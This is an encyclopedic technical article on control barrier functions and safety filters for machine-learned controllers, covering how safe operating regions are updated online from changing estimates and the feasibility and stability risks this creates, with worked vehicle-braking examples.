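# Adaptive safe operating regions for machine-learned controllers: how boundaries are updated online and the stability risks this creates

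## Safe regions, learned controllers and safety filters

An adaptive safe operating region is a set of states (such as positions, speeds and angles) to which a supervising program confines a machine. The program updates the region's boundary while the machine runs. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. It matters most for machines that run on a *learned controller*, which is a control policy produced by machine learning, usually a neural network, that proposes an action at each moment.

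According to *MonoRace* (2026), a paper on an autonomous racing drone, the best drone-racing controllers are now neural networks that learn by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. In 2022 a system named Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots head to head. Its network issued the same thrust and rotation-rate commands that human pilots give.

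*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that each family of methods supports, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the physics is "none intrinsic". Designers can deduct points for collisions during training, but the policy may still cause collisions when the reward outweighs the deduction. Engineers therefore often put the guarantee in a separate module, a *safety filter*, which changes the learned controller's proposed action only as far as safety requires. The filter needs a specification of which states are safe, which is hard to determine.

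### The constraint set and the safe region

The *state* $x$ collects the quantities that determine what the machine does next. For a vehicle driving straight at a wall two numbers are enough: the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $s$ towards it. The *input* $u$ is whatever the controller chooses, here the acceleration towards the wall, negative when the vehicle brakes. Motors and brakes have finite strength, so $u$ must lie in a set $U$, the *actuator limits*. Most of the theory works with the model

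$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where the dot means rate of change over time. The term $f$, the drift, gives the motion under zero input, and $g$ gives the effect of the input. For the vehicle, $\dot{d} = -s$ and $\dot{s} = u$: leave the pedals alone and it keeps rolling. Realistic models carry physical constants inside $f$ and $g$. The car model of Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, for instance, contains the car's mass and three drag coefficients that somebody has to measure.

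Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall at $s = 4$ m/s and can brake at $a = 2$ m/s². It needs $s^2/(2a) = 16/4 = 4$ m to stop. If it starts braking fully 3 m from the wall, it hits the wall at 2 m/s. The *constraint set* contains the states that are acceptable at this instant, which here are all those where the vehicle is not touching the wall. A *safe region* is a part of the constraint set in which some permitted control can keep the system for all future time. The largest safe region for the vehicle contains the states with distance $d \ge s^2/(2a)$ when it is approaching the wall, and every position short of the wall when it is standing still or backing away. The required distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 8 m/s it is 16 m.

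*Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the gap between the two sets as the basic problem of safety-critical control, because an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a critique of how roboticists use safety theorems, gives an absurdly extreme example. A vehicle that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light satisfies the position constraint at that instant, but no brake can prevent the crash. Speed also matters when obstacles are not straight ahead. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute the largest safe region for a small car on a race track and plot it at several speeds. As the car goes faster, the region's boundary moves inward from the track edges because the car needs more room to stop or turn away.

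### Forward invariance and the barrier condition

A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Nobody can follow every possible trajectory to check this, so the useful results give a condition that can be checked at individual states. The safe region is described by a function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the region and zero on its boundary. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed, under a regularity condition discussed below, that the region is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any boundary point.

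Nagumo's test concerns only the boundary, and a controller also needs to know how to behave on the way there. Some earlier barrier methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere. For the vehicle that would mean full braking the moment it moved towards the wall, even from 100 m away. The modern definition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out in *Control Barrier Functions*, is looser. A continuously differentiable $h$ is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if at every state under consideration the actuator limits allow an input $u$ with

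$$L_f h + L_g h\,u \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Here $L_f h$ is the rate at which the drift changes $h$, and $L_g h\,u$ is the rate that the input adds, so the left-hand side is $\dot{h}$. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and zero at zero. The condition means that some permitted input always keeps $h$ from falling faster than a limit, which tightens as the boundary gets closer. On the boundary the limit is zero, as in Nagumo's test.

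The choice of $\alpha$ sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. For the approaching vehicle take $h = d - s^2/(2a)$, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Then $\dot{h} = -s - (s/a)u$. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, $h$ is 6 m. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ the condition works out as follows:

| $\gamma$ (per second) | What the condition demands at 10 m and 4 m/s |
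|---|---|
| 0.25 | brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder |
| 0.5 | brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder |
| 1 | accelerate by no more than 1 m/s² |

The safe region is the same in all three rows. A small $\gamma$ makes the vehicle slow down early, and a large one lets it approach the boundary at speed and brake late.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each moment. If $k(x)$ is the learned controller's proposal, the filter applies

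$$u(x) = \underset{u \in U}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h + L_g h\,u \ge -\alpha(h).$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the filter brakes at 0.5 m/s² when the neural network proposes coasting, but leaves a proposal to brake at 1 m/s² unchanged. The condition is linear in $u$, so with simple actuator limits, computing the filter's output is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time use. The filter doesn't need access to the network's internals, which is much of its appeal.

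All of this requires a safe region, and there are three common ways to get one. A designer can write down a barrier function by hand or search for one numerically. Barrier functions take little computation to use, but Schoellig and colleagues caution that they generally cover only part of the largest safe region and are difficult to find for nonlinear systems. Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the system cannot avoid them. This recovers approximately the largest safe region, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a finite-horizon backup trajectory that ends in a small set already known to be safe, so it doesn't need to compute the full region explicitly.

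### What the invariance theorem requires

Ames and colleagues state the central theorem roughly as follows. If $h$ is a CBF on a set that contains the region, its gradient is non-zero everywhere on the boundary, and the controller is locally Lipschitz and always picks an input that meets the condition, then the region is forward invariant. The theorem is correct, but Kim complains that people quote its conclusion without checking its premises, which are the difficult part.

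The theorem can fail without the condition on the gradient, which an early statement of it omitted. For example, let a point move left along a line at constant speed, $\dot{x} = -1$, and let $h = x^3$ describe the region $x \ge 0$. Then $\dot{h} = -3x^2$, which equals $-\alpha(h)$ for $\alpha(h) = 3h^{2/3}$, an increasing function that is zero at zero. The barrier condition holds at every state in the region, but the point still leaves it. This happens because the gradient of $h$ vanishes at $x = 0$, so $\dot{h}$ is zero there no matter how the point moves.

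Far more often the problem is *feasibility*, whether at least one action within the actuator limits meets the condition. Kim distinguishes a *candidate* CBF, which is any smooth function that is non-negative only inside the constraint set, from a *valid* one, for which someone has shown feasibility at every state of the claimed region under the real limits. The obvious candidate for the wall is the distance to it, $h = d$. Its rate of change is $-s$, which does not contain $u$, so when the vehicle is close and fast the condition fails and no control action can restore it at that state. If an engineer assumes feasibility instead of proving it, the theorem reduces to the statement that the system is safe because some controller keeps it safe.

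The stopping-distance function passes the test because its rate of change under full braking, $u = -a$, is exactly zero, which is at least $-\alpha(h)$ wherever $h$ is non-negative. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues make the same argument for a car that must stay within 0.9 m of the lane centre under a cap on sideways acceleration. They subtract the sideways stopping distance, $\dot{y}^2/(2a_{\max})$, from the remaining margin and check that the permitted steering can keep the difference constant.

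Their cruise-control example shows that a barrier function may have to be redesigned when force limits are added later. The first function encoded only a headway rule, a following distance proportional to speed, and assumed unlimited wheel force. In simulation, the car came up behind a slower one at 10 m/s and kept its headway, but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. With wheel force bounded, the function could require more braking than the bounds allowed. The team had to design a new one, whose region contains only states from which the permitted braking is enough to keep the headway.

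These examples follow a general recipe. In the 2019 paper, Ames and colleagues fix an evasive manoeuvre, such as a hard stop or a swerve, and define $h(x)$ as the smallest clearance the system would have during the manoeuvre if it began at $x$. Under mild conditions, this $h$ is a valid CBF. For a vehicle braking in front of a wall, the recipe recovers $d - s^2/(2a)$.

The stopping-distance function works with any $\alpha$ because it already includes the braking limit. Many barrier functions in use do not include such a limit, and for them the choice of $\alpha$ determines feasibility. Kim simulated a robot with inertia among ten round obstacles, using a two-stage version of the barrier condition (a "high-order" CBF) that makes the input appear in a constraint on position. With both gains at 1 or 2, none of the 100 runs ended in a collision at any speed cap from 1 to 5 m/s. At a gain of 5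 and a cap of 3 m/s, 82% of runs ended in a collision, and in some settings up to 8% of runs reached a point where the optimisation had no solution. Kim treats a collision as proof that a setting is invalid, but does not take 100 runs without one as proof that it is valid.

If the barrier condition also holds outside the safe region, it drives a system that noise has pushed out back towards the region. Not every system can recover this way. In the wall example, once $h$ is negative, full braking only stops $h$ from falling further, and the vehicle hits the wall.

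The controller itself must also be locally Lipschitz, meaning that for nearby states the actions differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Without a condition like this, the equation of motion may have no solution or several, and then "the trajectory stays inside" has no definite meaning. The property is hard to check for a filter, because the filter's output is the solution to an optimisation problem and may have no explicit formula. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) criticises the usual practice of assuming the property for this reason. The 2016 paper did prove it for one version of the quadratic program, but the proof assumes that the input always affects the barrier function and that there are no actuator limits. The stopping-distance function violates the first assumption, because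 $L_g h = -s/a$ is zero at a standstill. Real filters also run on computers that update the input at intervals, and a condition that holds at each update can fail in between.

### Why driftless robots make weak tests

Many demonstrations use robots for which these difficulties do not arise. A *driftless* system has $f = 0$, so its state stays where it is when the input is zero. A wheeled robot that follows velocity commands perfectly is driftless, and so is a robot arm under the common simplification that its joints reach any commanded speed at once. Such a robot can always stay safe among fixed obstacles by standing still, so every constraint set is already a safe region.

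Kim compared a CBF filter with a naive rule that only forbids a collision at the next predicted step. On a driftless point robot and a driftless three-joint arm, neither method had any collisions. On the robot with inertia, 87% to 93% of runs under the naive rule ended in a collision, depending on the speed cap. Success on a driftless machine is therefore almost no evidence that the filter works, and papers that prove a theorem for general dynamics do not test it by running the filter on such a machine.

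Moving obstacles change the picture even for a driftless robot, because standing still is no longer safe. In a second study Kim sent a driftless robot with a learned controller through a crowd of up to 20 moving obstacles, 500 episodes per setting. At 20 obstacles:

| Controller | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 19.4% |
| Trained with an extra penalty for violating the barrier condition | 15.6% |
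| Learned controller with a CBF filter | 10.8% |
| Penalty in training and filter in operation | 9.8% |

The filter helped more than the penalty did, but about one episode in ten still had a collision. Kim attributes this to several constraints competing for limited actuation and to errors from running in discrete time steps. Both violate the theorem's assumptions, so the collisions do not contradict it.

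### Safety and stability

Staying inside a safe region and being stable are different properties. *Stability* means that a system's states stay bounded and settle, as do its estimates if it also learns while it runs. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction to computer science, where a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens and a liveness property means that something good eventually does.

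Safety and stability can each hold without the other. A drone that aims to hover half a metre from a wall may have a stable controller, meaning that in theory it always converges to the hover point. If it swings 80 cm past that point on the way, it still hits the wall. A drone that circles a room forever, well clear of the walls, is safe but not stable in this sense, because it never settles at its hover point.

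A safety filter therefore doesn't guarantee stability unless it is designed to. Ames and colleagues add a stability condition to the quadratic program with a slack variable, which lets the program violate that condition for a penalty, while the safety condition stays strict. When the two conflict, the program relaxes the stability condition, which delays convergence. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, likewise add separate stability mechanisms to a predictive filter that enforces the constraints, and test them on a driver-assistance task.

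### Why anyone would move the boundary

So far, the designer has known the vehicle's maximum deceleration. Suppose instead that it varies between 1 and 2 m/s², depending on the road surface. If the designer sets the boundary for the worst case, the filter reserves 8 m for a stop from 4 m/s, and half of that space is wasted on a dry road. At 4 m from the wall, the vehicle is limited to 2.8 m/s even when 4 m/s would be safe. Setting the boundary for 2 m/s² recovers the space, but the filter then allows 4 m/s at 4 m from the wall on the bad surface too, where the vehicle would hit the wall at 2.8 m/s even under full braking.

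In the second case, the filter works correctly but enforces the wrong set. The *estimated region* is the safe region implied by current beliefs about the system, and the *true region* is the safe region of the real system. The invariance theorem applies to the estimated region only if the model used to compute it is right.

The same trade-off appears when the uncertainty is broader than one constant. Designers often group everything the model leaves out, such as wind or friction, into a disturbance and assume a range for it, called the *disturbance bound*. According to *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), a tighter bound gives a larger safe region and more freedom to the learned controller, but a bound that misses part of the real disturbance may let the system take actions that lead to a violation. The paper's goal is the tightest bound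 that still covers the unknown dynamics with confidence, but there may be little data for choosing it before the machine has run.

The system collects that data as it operates. For example, a vehicle that has braked a few times on today's road has evidence of how well it can brake today. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) argues that a safe-learning system must use such evidence to update its guarantees, since the assumptions behind them may change. An update that adds states to the estimated region is an *expansion*, and one that removes states is a *contraction*. If the braking estimate rises from 1 to 2 m/s², the distance reserved for stopping from 4 m/s drops from 8 m to 4 m, and the filter immediately lets the learned controller use the other 4 m.

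## What changes when the boundary moves

A boundary can move for three reasons. The world can change, as when a truck backs towards the vehicle. The estimate can change while the world stays the same, as when a few stops show that the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. Or a tuning program can change a margin, for example by adding half a metre to the required clearance.

| What changes | Does the true region move? | What sets the boundary's speed |
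|---|---|---|
| The world: an obstacle approaches | Yes | How fast obstacles can move |
| The estimate: measured braking drops from 2 to 1.6 m/s² | No, unless the road changed too | The design of the estimator |
| The margin: required clearance grows by 0.5 m | No | The tuning rule |

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) retune a margin of this sort on a tracked robot. The robot locates itself with a camera and inertial sensors. Its position error grows between satellite fixes, so the margin it needs changes as it drives.

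The mathematics of the filter is much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A designer can limit how fast an estimate or a margin changes, but not how fast a truck moves. And if a new estimate is correct, delaying the update keeps a wrong boundary in force for longer.

### The condition for a moving boundary

For a fixed region, $h$ depended only on the state. Now write it as $h(x, t, \hat\theta)$. The time $t$ carries the motion of the world and any retuned margin, and $\hat\theta$ is the current parameter estimate, which for the vehicle is the estimated braking strength $\hat a$. By the chain rule, $\dot h$ gains one term for each new argument, and the barrier condition becomes

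$$L_f h + L_g h\,u + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial \hat\theta}\,\dot{\hat\theta} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

At every state and time considered, some input within the actuator limits must satisfy this condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the version with only the time term. Under the same regularity assumptions as for a fixed region, a controller that meets the condition keeps the state inside the moving region.

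The two new terms, like the drift term $L_f h$, do not contain $u$, which is why Kim calls $\partial h/\partial t$ an uncontrollable "virtual drift". When the boundary closes in, the new terms are negative and the actuator has to compensate. They are positive when the boundary recedes, which reduces the control effort needed.

For the vehicle, $h = d - s^2/(2\hat a)$, so $\partial h/\partial \hat a = s^2/(2\hat a^2)$. At 4 m/s and an estimated deceleration of 2 m/s², the boundary moves at a rate of 2 m per 1 m/s² change in the estimate. If the estimate falls by 0.1 m/s² each second, the boundary moves toward the vehicle at 0.2 m/s. At 8 m/s, the same fall moves it at 0.8 m/s, so an estimator that changes slowly enough for a car park may change far too quickly for a road.

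The designer often doesn't know how an obstacle will move, only how fast it could. The 2026 work covers this with a worst-case form of the condition,

$$\sup_{u \in U}\ \inf_{w \in W}\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial t} + \nabla_x h \cdot f(x,u,w)\right] \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $f(x,u,w)$ now stands for the whole equation of motion and $w$ for a disturbance from a known set $W$. The order matters: a single action has to work against every disturbance in the set. If a pedestrian could walk towards the vehicle at 2 m/s, the filter must allow for 2 m/s even while the pedestrian is standing still.

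Predictable motion is much easier to handle. Suppose a wall advances at constant speed and the vehicle can reverse. The designer can then replace $s$ in the stopping-distance function with the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. Full braking then holds $h$ constant, as it does for a fixed wall, and only changes in the wall's speed cause extra drift.

### Updates that arrive as jumps

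When a computer revises its estimate ten times a second, the boundary jumps at each revision. The derivative $\dot h$ does not exist at a jump, so the condition above cannot cover it, and the designer has to check each jump directly. An update is sound only if the current state lies in the new region and some permitted action at that state meets the new barrier condition.

An expansion always passes the check that the current state is inside the region, because a state inside the old region is also inside a larger one. But the controller may not be safe everywhere in the larger region. After a contraction, the current state may be outside the new region, even if the controller is safe everywhere within it.

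A vehicle is 4.2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, with an estimated braking strength of 2 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop, so it is inside the region with $h = 0.2$ m. A measurement then lowers the estimate to 1.6 m/s². The required distance rises to 5 m and $h$ falls to −0.8 m, although the vehicle's position and speed have not changed. The table shows the result of braking fully from this moment, with and without the update.

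| Estimate in use | True braking | Inside the estimated region? | Inside the true region? | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | No | No | Hits the wall at 1.6 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s² | 2 m/s² | No | Yes | Stops 0.2 m short |
| 2 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | Yes | No | Hits the wall at 1.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | Yes | Yes | Stops 0.2 m short |

If the lower estimate is right, the collision was already unavoidable before the update. The vehicle had to start braking at least 5 m from the wall, 0.8 m before it received the update, so the estimate came 0.2 s too late.

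If the lower estimate is wrong, the emergency response is unnecessary, but the supervising program cannot tell, because its numbers are the same either way. Full braking is sensible in both cases and has little downside here, since stopping in the remaining distance takes at least 1.9 m/s² anyway. The harm comes from other actions the engineer has set to trigger outside the region, such as swerving into the next lane or deploying a drone's parachute, which are bad responses to a measurement error.

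The update can also leave the filter's quadratic program with no solution. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition after the drop requires braking at 1.76 m/s², but the new actuator limit is 1.6 m/s². The filter then has no output unless the engineer wrote a fallback beforehand. Some designs can bring a state back inside the safe region, and *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for doing so in finite time under control limits, but no design can do this for a vehicle that cannot brake hard enough to stop.

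Rejecting any update that would leave the state outside the safe region keeps the quadratic program solvable, but the vehicle in the first row of the table still hits the wall. The rule turns that case into the one in the third row, where the estimate stays at 2 m/s² and the filter raises no alarm. A false expansion leads to the same case. Its first symptom is that the vehicle slows less than the model predicts, which at 4.2 m appears too late to prevent the collision. A false expansion can therefore go unnoticed until the vehicle needs to brake, whereas a false contraction wastes space and causes alarms that somebody will notice.

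One way to make jumps safe is to account for them in advance. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) treats a system that measures, estimates and acts in discrete steps. Its program computes the next parameter estimate before it chooses the action, so the action can allow for the coming jump. The safety condition then subtracts margins from the predicted change in the barrier function for the disturbance, the effect of parameter error on the prediction, and the step in the estimate. The last margin includes $L\,\|\delta\|$, where $\delta$ is the step and $L$ bounds how much the barrier function can change per unit of parameter.

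For the vehicle at 4 m/s, with estimates between 1.6 and 2 m/s², the smallest valid $L$ is 3.125 m per m/s². The drop of 0.4 m/s² therefore requires an allowance of 1.25 m, slightly more than the 1 m the boundary actually moves. A vehicle with a margin of only 0.2 m does not have enough room. The proof by Liu and colleagues therefore requires that a permitted action exist even for the largest step the estimator can take, and their estimator limits the length of each step.

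### Reserve braking buys contraction speed

How fast can the boundary close in on a vehicle that is already on it? Suppose the engineer drew the region for a braking strength $\hat a$ and the vehicle can really brake at $a$. Under full braking, and before counting any motion of the boundary,

$$\dot h = -s + \frac{s\,a}{\hat a} = s\left(\frac{a}{\hat a} - 1\right).$$

The boundary can advance at up to this speed without overtaking the vehicle. If the engineer drew the region for braking at 1.6 m/s² and the vehicle can brake at 2 m/s², the limit at a speed of 4 m/s is 1 m/s. The boundary reaches that limit when the estimate $\hat a$ falls at 0.32 m/s² per second. If the engineer drew the region for the full 2 m/s², the limit is zero, and any advance puts the vehicle outside.

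The 1 m/s limit on the boundary's speed falls as the vehicle slows. It is 0.5 m/s when the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s, and zero at a standstill, because a stopped vehicle can't avoid the boundary by braking. A full stop from 4 m/s takes 4 m and the region reserved 5 m, so the boundary can advance by 1 m in total before the vehicle comes to rest. A wall that keeps moving at 1 m/s will therefore hit the vehicle.

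A vehicle inside the region has a further allowance of $\alpha(h)$, but this is small near the boundary. Suppose $h$ is 0.2 m, $\alpha(h)$ is again $0.5h$, and the wall advances at 2 m/s. At 4 m/s, the condition now requires braking at 2.36 m/s². The vehicle is inside the region but has no permitted action, so a sound update must check actions as well as the state.

The reserve takes up space on every approach, even if the boundary never moves. It also depends on an assumption about the vehicle's braking strength. If the true value drops from 2 to 1.6 m/s², the region is still correct, but the reserve is gone and $h$ does not reflect the loss.

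### What the theorems prove when inputs have limits

Control theorists have proved surprisingly little about moving boundaries and limited actuators together. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, observe that most design methods either need an explicit model of how the constraint will move or assume very large, even unbounded, inputs. They consider the general problem open. What they solve is a restricted version, in which the region only grows or shrinks by a shift in the level of one fixed function:

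$$B(t,x) = b(x) + \lambda(t).$$

Here $b$ is an ordinary barrier function. The states with $b \ge 0$ form a core region, and $\lambda(t)$ moves the boundary outwards from it. The region is just the core when $\lambda = 0$, and includes every state with $b \ge -\Lambda$ when $\lambda$ reaches its largest permitted value, $\Lambda$.

The function $b$ must be *shiftable*, meaning its barrier condition holds both in the core and in the surrounding ring, where $b$ lies between $-\Lambda$ and 0. In the ring, $-\alpha(b)$ is positive, so the condition guarantees that some permitted input pushes the state inwards at a known minimum rate. Shiftability is a general form of reserve braking. The stopping-distance function for the vehicle's full braking strength is not shiftable, because outside the region full braking can stop $h$ from falling but cannot raise it.

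The theorem says that $B$ is a valid barrier function for the moving region, under the real input limits, if

$$\dot\lambda \ge -\alpha_\lambda(\lambda), \qquad \alpha_\lambda(\xi) \le -\alpha(-\xi) \ \text{ for } 0 \le \xi \le \Lambda,$$

where $\alpha_\lambda$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero and is either convex or concave. The reason is easiest to see on the boundary itself, where $b = -\lambda$. The inputs can raise $b$ there at a rate of at least $-\alpha(-\lambda)$. The region contracts at a rate of at most $\alpha_\lambda(\lambda)$, which is no larger. So the boundary never moves in faster than the actuators can move the state in.

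Under this theorem, the region can expand at any speed as long as $\lambda$ stays at or below $\Lambda$, but any jump must enlarge it. This is stricter than the check on a single update because the theorem covers every state in the region, and a sudden contraction always leaves some of those states outside. A filter that checks only the vehicle's actual state can accept some contractions that the theorem excludes.

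The permitted rate of contraction also falls to zero as $\lambda$ does. How quickly $\lambda$ can reach zero depends on the shape of $\alpha$. A linear $\alpha$, the common choice, allows at most exponential decay, so the region never fully shrinks to its core. For a three-wheeled robot, Wiltz and Dimarogonas derive an $\alpha$ containing a square root, which lets the region shrink to a waypoint in finite time.

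The limit on how fast the region can shrink comes partly from the analyst's method rather than the machine. In a simulation of a simplified quadcopter, a derivation by hand gave $\alpha(b) = 0.1b$. A numerical search for the least cautious valid function, with the same $b$ and the same thrust limits, gave $0.7b$, which allows the region to shrink seven times as fast.

An earlier version of the theorem, which Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2024) published in *From Time-Invariant to Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, required both $b$ and $\lambda$ to be smooth. The later proof allows corners in $b$ and upward jumps in $\lambda$. A third paper, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances*, turns to regions that travel or rotate. It relies on symmetry: a vehicle that handles the same way everywhere on a flat floor still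 has a valid barrier function when the designer slides the whole region sideways. If $p(t)$ describes where the region has moved to, the limit is

$$\|\dot p\| \le \frac{\alpha_p(\lambda)}{\ell_b\,\ell_D}.$$

The numerator is a guaranteed inward rate at a fixed reserve $\lambda$, and it must satisfy the same inequality as $\alpha_\lambda$ above. The denominators convert motion of the region into change in the barrier function. $\ell_b$ bounds how steep $b$ is, and $\ell_D$ bounds how far a given change in $p$ displaces the region. If $b$ changes by at most 1 per metre, the region slides without changing shape, and the guaranteed inward rate is 0.5 per second, then the region can move at 0.5 m/s in any direction. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula permits no motion, as in the vehicle example without reserve.

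In both 2025 results, the designer doesn't need to know the motion in advance, only a bound on its rate. The program can use the actual motion as it happens. Wiltz and Dimarogonas point out that if the constraint might move faster than the bound allows, the program may need a forecast so that it can start contracting the safe region early.

Six simulated systems that have to get past a growing obstacle illustrate the first theorem. A point robot that can move in any direction drives up to the obstacle and then backs away as it grows. The other five, including two bicycle models and a point robot that can only move forward, start avoiding the obstacle earlier because their barrier functions account for their limited agility. All six simulations use known dynamics, so they don't test what happens when the model of the machine is wrong.

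### Staying in the estimated region and staying in the true one

A proof about a moving region normally concludes that the state is inside the region at every moment. If the region is an estimate, the proof doesn't guarantee that the state is inside the true region. Suppose the vehicle coasts at 4 m/s from 4 m to 1 m from the wall, while a faulty estimator raises the braking estimate from the correct 2 m/s² to 8 m/s², fast enough to match the shrinking distance. The vehicle stays inside the estimated region because the estimate always implies that it can still stop, but it leaves the true region just after the 4 m mark.

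Safety requires the state to stay in the true region. Keeping it in the estimated region as that region changes is enough if the estimated region always lies inside the true one. Liu and colleagues define these two kinds of safety separately. A system is safe with respect to a sequence of sets if each step takes the state from the current set into the next. If every set in the sequence also lies inside one fixed set, the system is safe with respect to that fixed set too.

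Their main theorem guarantees safety with respect to the sequence of sets. Each set is defined by $B(x,\hat\theta)$, the barrier function at the current estimate, minus a term proportional to the square of the parameter error. Nobody can compute these sets while the machine runs, because the error is unknown, so they are used only in the proof. They match the true region only when the estimate is exact, and subtracting the squared term does not ensure that they lie inside it. The boundary of the vehicle's region shifts roughly in proportion to the error, and for small errors the squared term is smaller than this shift. Slightly overestimating braking strength can therefore leave a thin layer of states inside the set but outside the true region.

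In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a car follows another travelling at 22 m/s, but the controller is given only a range of 20 to 32 m/s for that speed. The drag coefficient is also uncertain. The filter kept the required headway under every simulated disturbance, and the controller without a filter did not. But the barrier function, $d - 1.8v - 0.5$ for a gap $d$ and the following car's speed $v$, contains neither unknown parameter, so the region it describes is the same for every estimate. The experiment supports the claim that the filter copes with an uncertain model, but doesn't test it with a moving boundary.

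A designer can secure the stronger claim by computing the region for the worst case that the evidence still allows. If tests show that braking strength is between 1.6 and 2 m/s², the region for 1.6 lies inside the true region whatever the actual value in that range. More data can only narrow the range, so the region can grow but not shrink, and no update leaves the vehicle outside it. This requires the braking strength to stay constant and the disturbance bound to be correct, and a patch of wet road may violate both conditions.

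The guarantee for a retuned margin is also conditional. Daş and colleagues evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated position and tighten it by terms with two adjustable parameters. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the original region while the position error is below a threshold, which is the first parameter divided by a bound on how sharply the controller reacts to a change in position. Above the threshold, it guarantees only that the robot stays in an inflated region, which can include states that the original excluded. The tuning program picks the parameters that minimize the inflation. An exact calculation would have to consider every position error within the known bound, but the program checks only a finite sample. The sample may miss the worst error, so the real inflation may be larger than the program calculates.

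## Boundaries that follow an estimated parameter

Adaptive control is the branch of control theory in which a controller revises its estimates of unknown physical constants while it runs. Its classical theorems are about stability. They bound the state and the parameter error together, so the state may travel a long way before it settles, which is no help to a vehicle near a wall. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, carried the method over to barrier functions, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so. They consider systems of the form

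$$\dot x = f(x) + F(x)\,\theta^* + g(x)u,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a list of unknown constants and the known matrix $F$ gives the effect of each one on the motion. A car's drag coefficients fit this form. Braking strength, the unknown in the last section, does not, because it sets the actuator limits instead of adding a term to the motion. So put the vehicle on a ramp of unknown slope. Gravity now adds a constant acceleration $\theta^*$ towards the wall, and $\dot s = u + \theta^*$. A 2% slope contributes about 0.2 m/s².

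### How the adaptive barrier function works

A function $h_a(x,\hat\theta)$ describes the estimated region. On the ramp it is $h_a = d - s^2/(2(a-\hat\theta))$, because gravity uses up part of the braking strength $a$. The proof needs a second function, which subtracts a penalty for the parameter error $\tilde\theta = \theta^* - \hat\theta$:

$$h = h_a(x,\hat\theta) - \tfrac12\,\tilde\theta^\top \Gamma^{-1}\tilde\theta.$$

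The *adaptation gain* $\Gamma$ is a positive-definite matrix that sets how fast the estimate changes. With one unknown parameter, it is a positive number $\gamma$. The penalty is never negative, so $h \ge 0$ implies $h_a \ge 0$. If $h$ starts non-negative and never decreases, the system stays in the estimated region.

Differentiating $h$ gives

$$\dot h = \frac{\partial h_a}{\partial x}\left(f + F\theta^* + gu\right) + \frac{\partial h_a}{\partial\hat\theta}\,\dot{\hat\theta} + \tilde\theta^\top\Gamma^{-1}\dot{\hat\theta}.$$

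The filter cannot evaluate the first term, because it contains $\theta^* = \hat\theta + \tilde\theta$. Taylor and Ames choose the update law so that the last term cancels the unknown part:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\Gamma\left(\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial x}F\right)^{\!\top}.$$

Only computable quantities remain:

$$\dot h = \frac{\partial h_a}{\partial x}\left[f + F\left(\hat\theta - \Gamma\left(\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial\hat\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\right) + gu\right].$$

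A function $h_a$ is an *adaptive CBF* if, for every parameter value, some permitted input makes this expression non-negative. The filter applies whichever such input is closest to the one the learned controller proposes. The correction inside the inner brackets compensates for the boundary's motion and is zero if the region doesn't depend on the parameter.

It remains to make $h$ non-negative at the start. This takes a start strictly inside the estimated region, a known bound $c$ on the initial parameter error, and a large enough gain:

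$$\gamma \ge \frac{c^2}{2h_a(0)}.$$

With several unknowns, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ must meet this bound. Starting nearer the boundary demands faster adaptation, and so does a worse initial guess:

| Bound on initial error $c$ | Starting value $h_a(0)$ | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

The parameter must also stay constant. If $\theta^*$ changes, $\dot h$ gains a term that nothing cancels.

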